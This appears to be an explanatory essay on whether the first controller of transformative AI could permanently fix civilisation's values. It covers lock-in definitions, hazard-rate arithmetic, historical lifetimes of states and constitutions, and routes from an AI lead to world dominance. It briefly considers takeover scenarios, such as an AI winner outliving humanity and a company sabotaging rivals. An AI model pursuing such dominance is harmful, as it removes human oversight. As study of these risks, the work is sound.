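# Whether first control of transformative AI gives a lasting or only a temporary say over values

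## What first control, a lasting say and lock-in mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers who study the long-term future disagree about how much depends on who controls it first. Some think the winner could set civilisation's values for as long as civilisation lasts. Others expect the winner's influence to fade, as it has after earlier contests for power, because rivals catch up and successors want different things. They expect that after some centuries the world would look much as it would have looked anyway.

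How long a say must last to count as lasting is partly a matter of convention. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" for a society whose rulers or dominant ideologies stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years, and "dynamism" for one where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. By that standard, an empire that lasted a thousand years would not count as lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) counts values as locked in only if they last for millions of years. An order that stood for fifty thousand years would not qualify, although it would last about ten times as long as recorded history so far.

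The temporary case can also be defined fairly exactly. In an essay from the collection *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes an effect as "washing out" by some time T if it makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of anything after T. Unpredictable differences don't count. For example, a sneeze in 1750 may have changed who was born ever since, but nobody could have used it to steer what followed.

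### From first control to dominance

Karnofsky introduced the term transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and listed kinds of system that would probably qualify. One is AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives the transformation. Another is AI that could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of a human worker. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also qualify if they were powerful enough to drive the transformation themselves.

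Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a narrower idea: AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The gap between the terms affects how long a winner could expect to stay on top. A leap in automated surveillance might let one state dominate the others while that state still depended on ageing officials and soldiers who might refuse orders. The case that Finnveden and colleagues make for very long-lived institutions assumes AGI, because machines could then do all the work an institution needs in order to survive. (They think somewhat weaker AI might be enough.)

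First control means being the first person, company, state or AI system able to direct the most capable AI. Building the AI isn't enough, because a laboratory loses control to the model if the model doesn't follow its instructions, and to the state if the government seizes its data centres.

First control may or may not bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The size of the lead needed depends on how powerful everyone else is. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. A nuclear-armed state can threaten to ruin most of the planet and still have no means of governing it.

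Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the ranking of routes is probably more useful than the figures. The ranking is a reason to distinguish who built the AI from who ends up dominant.

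A lead of this kind is a positional good, meaning that its value to the holder depends on others having less of it. A fleet of combat drones, for example, gives no advantage once every rival has the same fleet, whereas a cure for cancer is worth just as much to a patient when others can get it too. Control of advanced AI offers both kinds of good, so how much a party loses by coming second depends on which kind it cares about.

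If somebody does come to dominate, the result might be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single highest decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The idea is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and outsiders benefit from joining. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

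Bostrom's definition of a singleton doesn't require permanence, even though a singleton can stop every threat to itself. A democratic singleton, for example, could vote to dissolve itself. Bostrom conjectures separately that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

Finnveden and colleagues use a more concrete concept, a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power (at least for a while) and acts to keep it. Bostrom's universal moral code would be a singleton but not a dominant institution, because it has no military or economic power.

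### Three accounts of permanence

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes, meaning events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by which aspects of the future they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Elsewhere in the book he describes these aspects as "almost impossible to change", and later writers have treated that phrase as a definition of lock-in.

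Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Uncertainty here is judged from the view of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat things like the weather as chance. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. Lock-in also occurs if independent colonists scatter so widely that nobody could ever again coordinate them all, so it does not require a ruler. Global value lock-in is the special case in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

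In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) thinks the word "lock-in" has caused confusion and prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". It refers to effects that could easily have gone otherwise and that last for a large part of civilisation's future. MacAskill adds that effects worth acting on should also predictably change how good we expect the far future to be.

These accounts mostly agree about ordinary cases but disagree about unusual ones. Suppose a government gains uncontested power over the world and could easily rewrite its constitution, but never does in ten million years. By Ord's phrase nothing has locked in, because change would be easy. One could reply that change is almost impossible for everybody outside the government. But then the definition needs a list of whose abilities count, and Finnveden and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw one up for beings created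 to dislike certain changes. For example, an AI system built to guard a constitution might have the physical means to amend the text but be designed never to want to. There is no good answer to whether it "can" amend the text, but the imagined observer can settle whether it will. The uncertainty account therefore handles the case, and so does MacAskill's, provided that someone else might have won and governed differently. Ord used his phrase to describe unrecoverable dystopias, and it fits the people living in one well enough.

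MacAskill imagines a case in which the winner's values do change. Either the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligence that does what its controllers intend, and whichever country wins, its regime then changes dramatically over time. Nothing is locked in here under Ord's phrase, again, or under any definition that requires a locked-in feature to stay the same. The Formation Research essay *What is Lock-In?* defines a locked-in feature in this way, as one that holds constant, within reasonable error bounds, from one time to a much later one. The Great Wall of China qualifies, at 2,600 years. The hegemon's values would qualify only if the error bounds were wide enough to include almost any values.

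The uncertainty account does better because it concerns where a feature will end up and allows for change along the way. But whether something counts as lock-in then depends on how much uncertainty disappears. Suppose that before the contest the observer thinks the far future is equally likely to be free or despotic. A win for one side would raise the chance of freedom to 60%, and a win for the other would lower it to 40%. (The numbers are invented.) Both futures remain possible whoever wins, so little has locked in. Yet the outcome of the contest makes a permanent difference of 20 percentage points to the chance of a free future, which is a persistent effect on MacAskill's account.

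MacAskill grants that the two accounts differ mainly in degree, and that lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence with no sharp threshold. The more permissive account seems more useful for judging first control, because a winner can permanently shift the odds without settling the outcome.

None of these definitions distinguishes change that a society wants from change it does not intend. Value drift is change in what an agent, institution or society values that its earlier self did not intend. An AI system drifts, for example, if learning new facts on the job leaves it with different goals. A legislature does not drift when it amends a law after open debate, under rules its founders wrote for that purpose. Finnveden and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own definition, which groups a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess with a thoughtful society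 that stays open to argument but has already reflected so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

### Rulers, institutions, values and resources

Four things can persist after someone gains first control of transformative AI: a ruler, an institution, a set of values, or a share of resources. Any of them can last without the others, though people tend to conflate them.

If medicine ends ageing, or if computers can run copies of human minds, one person might hold power for millions of years. MacAskill notes that even a global dictator might later reflect at length on their values or cede power. The same person could also stay in power while parties, constitutions and creeds changed.

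An institution can last because it lets its rulers and values change. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that only a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, could alter. Its founders would have a lasting say over how people make decisions, but very little over the outcomes.

Values can survive the institutions that first carried them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that religious practices last for centuries in part because people can store and copy scriptures unchanged. A scripture can also pass from one kingdom to the next. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is the extreme version, since it involves no ruler or government at any point.

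Resources are the least familiar case. If star systems turn out to be much easier to hold than to seize, whoever first acquires them, whether by arriving first, winning an auction or under some agreed scheme, could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill allows for trade and gifts afterwards, but expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one. The owners might still change their government and religion many times, and no owner need rule any other. The solar system alone offers perhaps a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company could use this energy to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by outgrowing its rivals, without attacking them.

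MacAskill holds that whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular individual or regime does, and he counts any rule for how values should change on reflection as one of those values. That seems right when the question is about a say over values. If a dynasty rules for a billion years but comes to want what its defeated rivals would have wanted, its victory has made little difference except to who rules. How long dictators stay in office and how long constitutions survive are therefore evidence about rulers and institutions, but they don't directly show how long a founder's values last.

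### Five pictures of the long-run future

Finnveden and colleagues begin with five claims, lettered A to E, about what will happen to intelligent life. The right-hand column below adds what each claim would mean for whoever controls transformative AI first.

| Picture | What happens | First control is |
|---|---|---|
| A | Humanity almost certainly goes extinct within a million years | Temporary: a human winner's say ends with the species |
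| B | Darwinian pressure spreads life through the stars and shapes it toward maximal reproductive fitness | Temporary: the winner's values give way to whatever reproduces best |
| C | Moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one particular higher goal | Irrelevant in the end: every winner arrives at the same place |
| D | Nobody can ever predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next 1,000 years | Temporary: the winner's influence dissolves into later choices |
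| E | Society can stabilise many of its features for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes | Possibly lasting: early events decide which shape |

Finnveden and colleagues argue for E because they think AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values and to run institutions that pursue them faithfully. Their claim is about what is possible, and they accept that the world might still tend strongly toward A, B or C. They regard only D as unlikely.

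The entries for A and C need qualifying. Under A, extinction ends a human winner's say, but an AI winner might outlive humanity and keep pursuing its goals. Under C, convergence depends on reflection. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even if all philosophically ambitious institutions end up behaving alike, an institution that refuses to conduct certain philosophical inquiries could keep its original values. A winner who banned moral philosophy might therefore have a lasting say even where C would otherwise hold.

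E is necessary for a lasting say, but it does not guarantee one to the winner of an AI race. The early event that shapes what follows could be a treaty or the rule for allotting star systems, and it could come decades after the race ends, when someone else is in charge.

### Hazard rates

"Lasting" and "temporary" are the ends of a scale, and a single number can place an arrangement on it. The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per year that an arrangement still standing will end. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving one short stretch of length t/n is about 1 − ht/n. Surviving n such stretches in a row has probability (1 − ht/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the stretches get shorter this approaches

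chance of surviving t years = e^(−ht).

An arrangement with a constant hazard rate h has a mean lifetime of 1/h. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the mean is 100 years. The arrangement has about a 50% chance of lasting 69 years, a 37% chance of lasting 100 years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Lock-in in the sense used in *AGI and Lock-in* requires a far lower hazard rate. To have even odds of lasting a million years, an arrangement needs a constant hazard rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per year. Even a regime ten times as durable as the one just described, with a mean lifetime of a thousand years, would have a hazard rate about 1,400 times too high.

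A constant hazard rate is only an assumption, however, and the result depends heavily on it. When h varies, the chance of survival depends on the hazard added up over all the years. If a regime starts at 1% a year and halves its hazard rate every century, the total never exceeds about 1.44, so the regime has a chance of e^(−1.44), or roughly 24%, of never ending. A dominant power's ability to keep lowering its hazard rate may therefore matter more to how long it lasts than how secure it looks on the day it wins.

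The same arithmetic applies to entering a stable state. Finnveden and colleagues reason that if society has a fixed chance each year of falling into an arrangement that then lasts, it will eventually fall into one. They take this as a solid reason to expect that some features of society will stabilise. But the arrangement that lasts may not be the first controller's. Suppose the first controller's order has a 1% chance each year of collapsing and a 0.5% chance each year of becoming permanent. The chance that it becomes permanent before it collapses is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. There is a two in three chance that it collapses first and somebody else gets the next attempt.

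## How long rulers' and founders' values have lasted in the past

Nobody has yet gained a lasting say over the world's values, though many have tried. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, and it fell after 12 years. The Aztec empire stood for about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed it. Some creeds and constitutions have lasted longer, but those that survive have changed a great deal. A sceptic can reasonably ask why the first controller of transformative AI would succeed where every earlier ruler and founder failed.

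How much this record proves depends on how quickly past arrangements ended, and on whether the things that ended them will still be around.

### Measured lifetimes

Constitutions have the clearest record, because each has a start date and most have an end date. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to identify every major constitutional change in every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792 new constitutional systems. New constitutions had replaced 518 of them, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. In this count a constitution lives on if people change it by its own amendment procedure, and dies if they bypass that procedure. (By this rule the US Constitution ended the Articles of Confederation, because its drafters ignored the procedure they were supposed to follow.)

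Elkins and colleagues then used survival analysis, which estimates how long constitutions last from those that have ended, while accounting for those still in force. They estimated that more than half end before they are 20 years old. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

The abstract of another version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years. At a constant hazard rate of about 5.9% a year (1/17), a constitution would have about a 1 in 350,000 chance of lasting 217 years, the age Elkins and colleagues gave for the US Constitution. Even among 792 constitutions, a survivor that old would be very surprising, so constitutions can't all face the same constant risk.

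In the data, older constitutions are less likely to end than younger ones. Elkins and colleagues suggest that constitutions may gain stature over time and become part of a country's culture. But the same pattern would appear if fragile constitutions ended first and sturdier ones survived, even if no constitution became safer with age. Survival certainly differs widely between regions. The legal scholar Jones counts 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, with a mean life of 43 years. Those now in force there are 105 years old on average.

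Constitutions also tended to last longer if their adoption gave them legitimacy, for example through a referendum, and if they were easy to amend. But easy amendment helps a constitution survive by letting its contents change, so a long-lasting constitution doesn't necessarily give its founders a lasting say. Some provisions do last. Mexico's 1917 constitution strictly limits presidents to one term, and no president had managed to get around that limit when Elkins and colleagues wrote.

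Empires last longer than constitutions. Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found a mean lifetime of about 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) covered 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. That mean corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.34% a year. In both studies the lifetimes roughly fitted a constant hazard rate, so an empire that had stood for five centuries was about as likely to end in a given year as one that had stood for five years. The constant rate fits fairly well even for the longest-lived empires. It predicts that about six of Ciliberti's 168 would last more than 1,000 years, and at least five did.

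The reigns of Chinese emperors followed the same pattern on a shorter timescale. *Here today, gone tomorrow* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found that reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, which is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 6.9% a year.

Studies disagree on whether a state's risk of ending stays constant as it ages. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions could make older states more fragile. Washington State University's press release on the study, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), puts the sample at 324 states and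 contrasts them with humans, whose risk of dying doubles every six to seven years. An article on the website Resilience says two databases produced similar results.

The disagreement may come partly from what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how one of the databases was built. In MOROS, a state can end through full collapse, a change of form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup, such as one that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Splitting long histories this way leaves fewer states that reach a great age.

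Kemp also left out 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain. These include Elam and the Venetian Empire, and Ciliberti lists both Elam and the Republic of Venice among the five longest-lived empires. Leaving out such long-lived polities would tend to make older polities look more likely to end than they were.

Whichever pattern is right, none of these studies found that states become less likely to collapse as they age. That supports the sceptic, because a regime with a constant risk of collapse will eventually collapse, however small the risk is.

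### Values that outlived their founders

An institution's values may outlast it. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, compared with 0.98 between a constitution amended in the usual way and its earlier version. A good deal therefore carries over even when a constitution is officially replaced. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844, and its government stayed authoritarian through all of them.

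A constitution can also outlast the purpose for which it was written. General Pinochet's regime in Chile commissioned the constitution of 1980 to entrench its authoritarian practices, but the document survived the return to democracy, with significant amendments.

Religions are the best evidence that values can last. Finnveden and colleagues observe in *AGI and Lock-in* that the people who wrote the Bible influence today's world more than people who lived before writing do. But they add that nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise, because those writers didn't record enough of their views. Later readers have to decide, so much of the say over what a founder's words mean can pass to them even when the words last for two thousand years.

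MacAskill credits the founders of the United States with enshrining liberal values that have persisted, "in modified but recognisable form", and gained in power for over 250 years. He thinks that if the United States then built those values into institutions run by AI, the founders might turn out to have steered the very long-run future. The values have been modified partly because Supreme Court judges have had to fill in the details of a vague eighteenth-century text. A founder who cared about the broad direction of the country would probably be pleased with the result, but one who cared about the details has lost much of what he wanted.

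Destroying a creed may be easier than preserving one. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By MacAskill's account, it killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It has not regained power since. An imposed doctrine could be much less durable. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. The winner of a struggle over values might therefore be able to eliminate some creeds permanently, but not permanently determine which of the remaining ones people choose.

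Economists have tried to measure persistence statistically by testing whether a feature of places in the distant past predicts a feature of the same places today, after allowing for other differences. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) studied antisemitism in Germany this way and found that places with medieval pogroms against Jews later showed more support for Nazi persecution. If they are right, local antisemitism lasted through nearly six centuries of wars, changes of ruler and religious upheaval.

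The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that most such results are reliable. In an early paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly argued that the usual methods overstate the evidence because neighbouring places resemble each other. If one German town is prosperous and Protestant, the next town probably is too, so a sample of 300 towns may contain far fewer than 300 independent pieces of information. Broad geographical trends add to the problem. Many things in Italy vary from north to south, for example, so any two of them will tend to look related.

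Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated the effect with invented data. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Nearby towns got similar values, but the historical values were unrelated to the modern ones. They then measured the apparent link between the two with a t-statistic, which should exceed 2 (in either direction) only about 5% of the time when no link exists. Under a standard method that ignores location, it exceeded 2 in 38% of the simulations. In 8% it exceeded 4, which researchers would normally treat as overwhelming evidence.

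Conley and Kelly reran a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies in major journals. They added flexible controls for geographical trends and grouped nearby places into a few large clusters, so that neighbours no longer counted as independent evidence. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level.

Voigtländer and Voth's result was one of the two extra ones. Its p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no link, rose from about 0.01 to 0.07. It held up better than most of the literature, but the evidence is now suggestive at best. Conley and Kelly add that they haven't disproved any individual study. They say the legacies of history may be large or trivial, and that which is true can't be determined from the available data.

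Having a lasting effect is also different from having a lasting say, since an effect can be unintended. One well-known persistence study links the slave trade to slower development in Africa today. Even if that link is real, the slave traders weren't trying to shape African incomes centuries later. Likewise, the people who took part in medieval pogroms presumably weren't trying to influence twentieth-century politics. Persistence studies, when they hold up, show that past events can have effects for a long time, but not that anyone in the past could have steered those effects.

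### Four causes of past instability

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues suggest four reasons why governments have failed to last: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete, but they think advanced AI could weaken all four.

Foreign intervention includes conquest, which ended both the Reich and the Aztec empire. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime just by existing. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in non-totalitarian countries were richer and happier. Japan's rulers almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a long time while the country was isolated, but re-equipped with them after an American fleet arrived in 1853, because they now had to worry about an outside power that hadn't adopted the same policy.

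New technology can change a society's values without anyone first defeating its government. It can change which values help a group to succeed. Farming let large numbers of people live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and people probably became more accepting of hierarchy as a result. Technology can also change which ideas spread, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism.

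Rebellions come in two kinds. In one, people the regime depends on, such as the army, launch a coup or let one happen. In the other, the rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal and fight. A ruler can prevent the first kind by finding more reliable supporters, but needs overwhelming strength to rule out the second.

The history of constitutions suggests another danger, which is that the person in charge may break the rules. Elkins and colleagues treat ambitious executives as the main threat to a constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and a longer time in office. A founder who creates an office and wants a lasting say has to worry about everyone who will later hold it.

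Ageing and death are the most disputed of the four causes. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, because new leaders wanted different things and had the power to get them. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, he thinks there is an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia today. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis in which he found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

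Caplan's estimate is bold. Stalin died in 1953, so an 80% chance of surviving about seventy more years in power implies a risk of roughly 0.3% a year that his rule would end. Ciliberti's empires ended at about that rate, and empires usually far outlast their emperors. The Chinese reigns also give Sandberg some support. Haywood and colleagues found that the risk of a reign ending didn't rise the longer an emperor had ruled. We would expect it to rise if old age had been the main cause.

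But Caplan and Sandberg could both be mostly right, because an average dictator is much less secure than Stalin was. Here is a simple model with invented numbers. Suppose a typical dictator has a 6% chance each year of losing power to a coup, revolt or invasion, and a 2% chance of dying of old age. The mean time in power is 1/0.08, or 12.5 years. Without ageing it would be 1/0.06, or about 16.7 years, a gain of roughly four years. Now take a very secure dictator with only a 0.5% chance each year of being overthrown and the same 2% chance of dying. Ending ageing would raise the mean from 40 years to 200. (In reality the risk of dying rises with age, but the same point applies.)

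So a small average effect is compatible with a very large effect on the few rulers who have already dealt with their other problems. Those rulers matter most here because a first controller of transformative AI would presumably start out far more secure than an ordinary dictator. Death may also be becoming more important relative to coups. The political scientist Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and dictators becoming better at holding on to power.

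A ruler who stays alive and in office may still change their values. Robin Hanson (2022) argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality is nowhere near enough to produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations are "roughly immortal", he says, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that people change their values within a lifetime, and that even software, which doesn't age biologically, tends to stop working properly as the years pass.

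A reader replied under the post that firms do age, because founders leave and the knowledge that made the firm successful gets lost. A firm may be able to last indefinitely, but the people who give it its values keep being replaced. The same is true of cities and nations, which also face rivals and new technology, so all three are poor tests of what would happen if all four causes went away at once. Changes of mind within one person are harder to dismiss, since nobody is replaced. But people change their minds partly in response to other people and new circumstances, so this isn't a clean test either. Hanson seems right that ending death wouldn't be enough, but his examples don't show whether ending all four causes would be.

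### Whether past change predicts future change

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux but denies that this shows it will stay that way. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot.

The analogy shows that past change and future stability are compatible. It doesn't alone give a reason to expect stability, because a roulette ball stops due to friction and history might have no equivalent. MacAskill's reason for expecting stability is that the causes of past change are likely to end. People in the past died, couldn't determine the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably represent them afterwards. They also couldn't prevent rivals and surprises. If future rulers could overcome all of these limits, the lifetimes of past empires would reflect a risk that no longer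 existed.

To achieve lock-in, a future world order would have to eliminate almost all of the risk of ending that past empires faced. If it began with the same risk as one of Ciliberti's empires, 1 in 298 a year, and then eliminated the causes of 99% of that risk, it would last about 30,000 years on average, which is still far too short. To have even odds of surviving a million years, it would need to eliminate about 99.98% of the risk, if the annual risk stayed constant after that.

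The disagreement is therefore about how much risk would remain once the known causes were gone. History is little help here, because no past state got rid of all of them, and a small remaining risk would have been impossible to detect among the larger ones. The historical record the sceptic cites is good evidence that lasting control is impossible under the conditions rulers have faced so far, but much weaker evidence about conditions nobody has faced.

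In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also describes a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". He compares societies to molten glass, which is easy to shape at first and hard to change once it has cooled. His main example is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when many philosophies competed. By the Song dynasty, over a thousand years later, China's philosophical culture had become much harder to change. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools.

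Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill gives no way to measure how plastic a society is and doesn't really show that our own age is unusually plastic. Elsewhere in the book, MacAskill even refers to a "single global culture", which sounds more like a society that has already become rigid. Without a measure, it is easy to pick a lively period, notice that a calmer one came later, and treat the difference as a general law.

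Schliesser also points out that historians call the time of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period. China then had many competing states as well as many competing philosophies, and he thinks the absence of an empire helped keep the philosophies alive. (He doesn't think war is necessary for this, and faults MacAskill for neglecting the institutions that can keep a peaceful society diverse.) If he is right, whether values become fixed depends largely on whether one power takes over, and not just on how much time passes. Schliesser notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest.

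Imperial China fits this account reasonably well. Its emperors' reigns had a half-life of ten years and its dynasties kept falling, yet according to MacAskill its philosophical culture became more rigid. Some of the ideas that flourished under these rulers lasted much longer than the rulers did. However, no empire has ever covered the whole world, so even China's rulers always had outsiders to contend with.

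## Whether a lead in AI turns into dominance over everyone else

Past rulers always had rivals they could not get rid of. Whoever first controls transformative AI would start out with rivals too, perhaps only a few months behind. To dominate them, the leader would have to pull so far ahead that the rivals could no longer resist. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that this could happen if AI improved fast enough.

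Suppose one project builds an AI system that is as good at AI research as the project's own staff. The system designs a better version of itself, the better version does the same, and within days or weeks the project has a superintelligence. Competing technology projects are usually months or years apart. If the climb from human level to superintelligence takes less time than that, the first project will finish before the second one starts. For a while only that project will have superintelligent scientists, hackers and strategists, and it might be able to use them to disarm everybody else. If the climb takes decades, several projects will probably be making it at the same time, and none will get far ahead.

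### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. How far ahead the leader is at any moment then depends on the shape of the growth curve. Under exponential growth, capability doubles in a fixed time of D months, so the leader is always ahead by a factor of

2^(6/D).

If capability doubles every year, the factor is 1.41, and it will still be 1.41 a decade later.

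Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of months left before a "blow-up date" at which the formula gives infinity. A follower six months behind has s + 6 months left before its own blow-up date, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

(1/s) ÷ (1/(s + 6)) = (s + 6)/s.

| Months before the leader's blow-up date | Leader's advantage, hyperbolic growth | Leader's advantage, exponential growth (doubling yearly) |
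|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.41 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but under hyperbolic growth its position gets much worse because the leader gets more and more done in those six months.

Growth might speed up like this if AI does the research that improves AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the work, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort would grow at roughly AI's rate. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary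 progress, so the leader could have a large advantage even if growth never became hyperbolic.

Real growth can't continue to infinity, and once it hits a limit the follower catches up. Suppose growth follows the hyperbolic curve until the leader is one month from the blow-up date, and then stops at a ceiling. At that point the leader is seven times as capable as the follower. Three months later it is four times as capable, and after six months the follower has reached the ceiling too. The leader is at least four times as capable for only four months in total, and it would have to act in that time to turn its lead into dominance.

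Nobody knows how large a lead in capability would be enough for dominance. "Seven times as capable" has no clear military meaning, and the figure depends heavily on what one measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better hardware and methods together improved the best models each year as much as a 30-fold increase in training computation would have. On that measure, a six-month lead is already a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30), yet no AI company can disarm its rivals with such a lead.

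### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A leader might not need to disarm anyone if its economy grew large enough. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, explores this route. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and two economies growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AGI could change this because a country could use its output to make more labour, in the form of robots and computer chips, and use that labour to make more output. Growth would become hyperbolic, so the larger of two economies would grow faster. Without trade or copying, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

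Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. Even if it does, trade among other countries could stop a leading country from outgrowing them. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries producing the other three quarters traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else.

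Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to dominate everyone else. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%, whereas the share itself can't rise eightfold from 25%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

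A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But even if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would recover in about 19 months if its economy doubled every year. It might also avoid the loss by decoupling gradually, or by threatening to leave and then negotiating trade on terms that kept it ahead. This seems economically sound but is less convincing politically, because many Americans would object to making themselves and other democracies poorer in order to dominate them. Davidson thinks it more likely that a group of allied democracies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a small group would first seize power in the leading country.

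Davidson also asks whether a single company could come to dominate everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, which it might prolong by buying up most of the world's AI chips or sabotaging its rivals with cyberattacks. Before the monopoly ended, it would need to own more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would turn $1 trillion into only about $1.7 trillion in nine months.

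A later note in the essay raises the odds somewhat because the company's AI might by then be far beyond AGI. Still, capital would have to grow much faster than expected, and the government would have to let a private company acquire the industrial base for an army.

### Copying, theft and slow adoption

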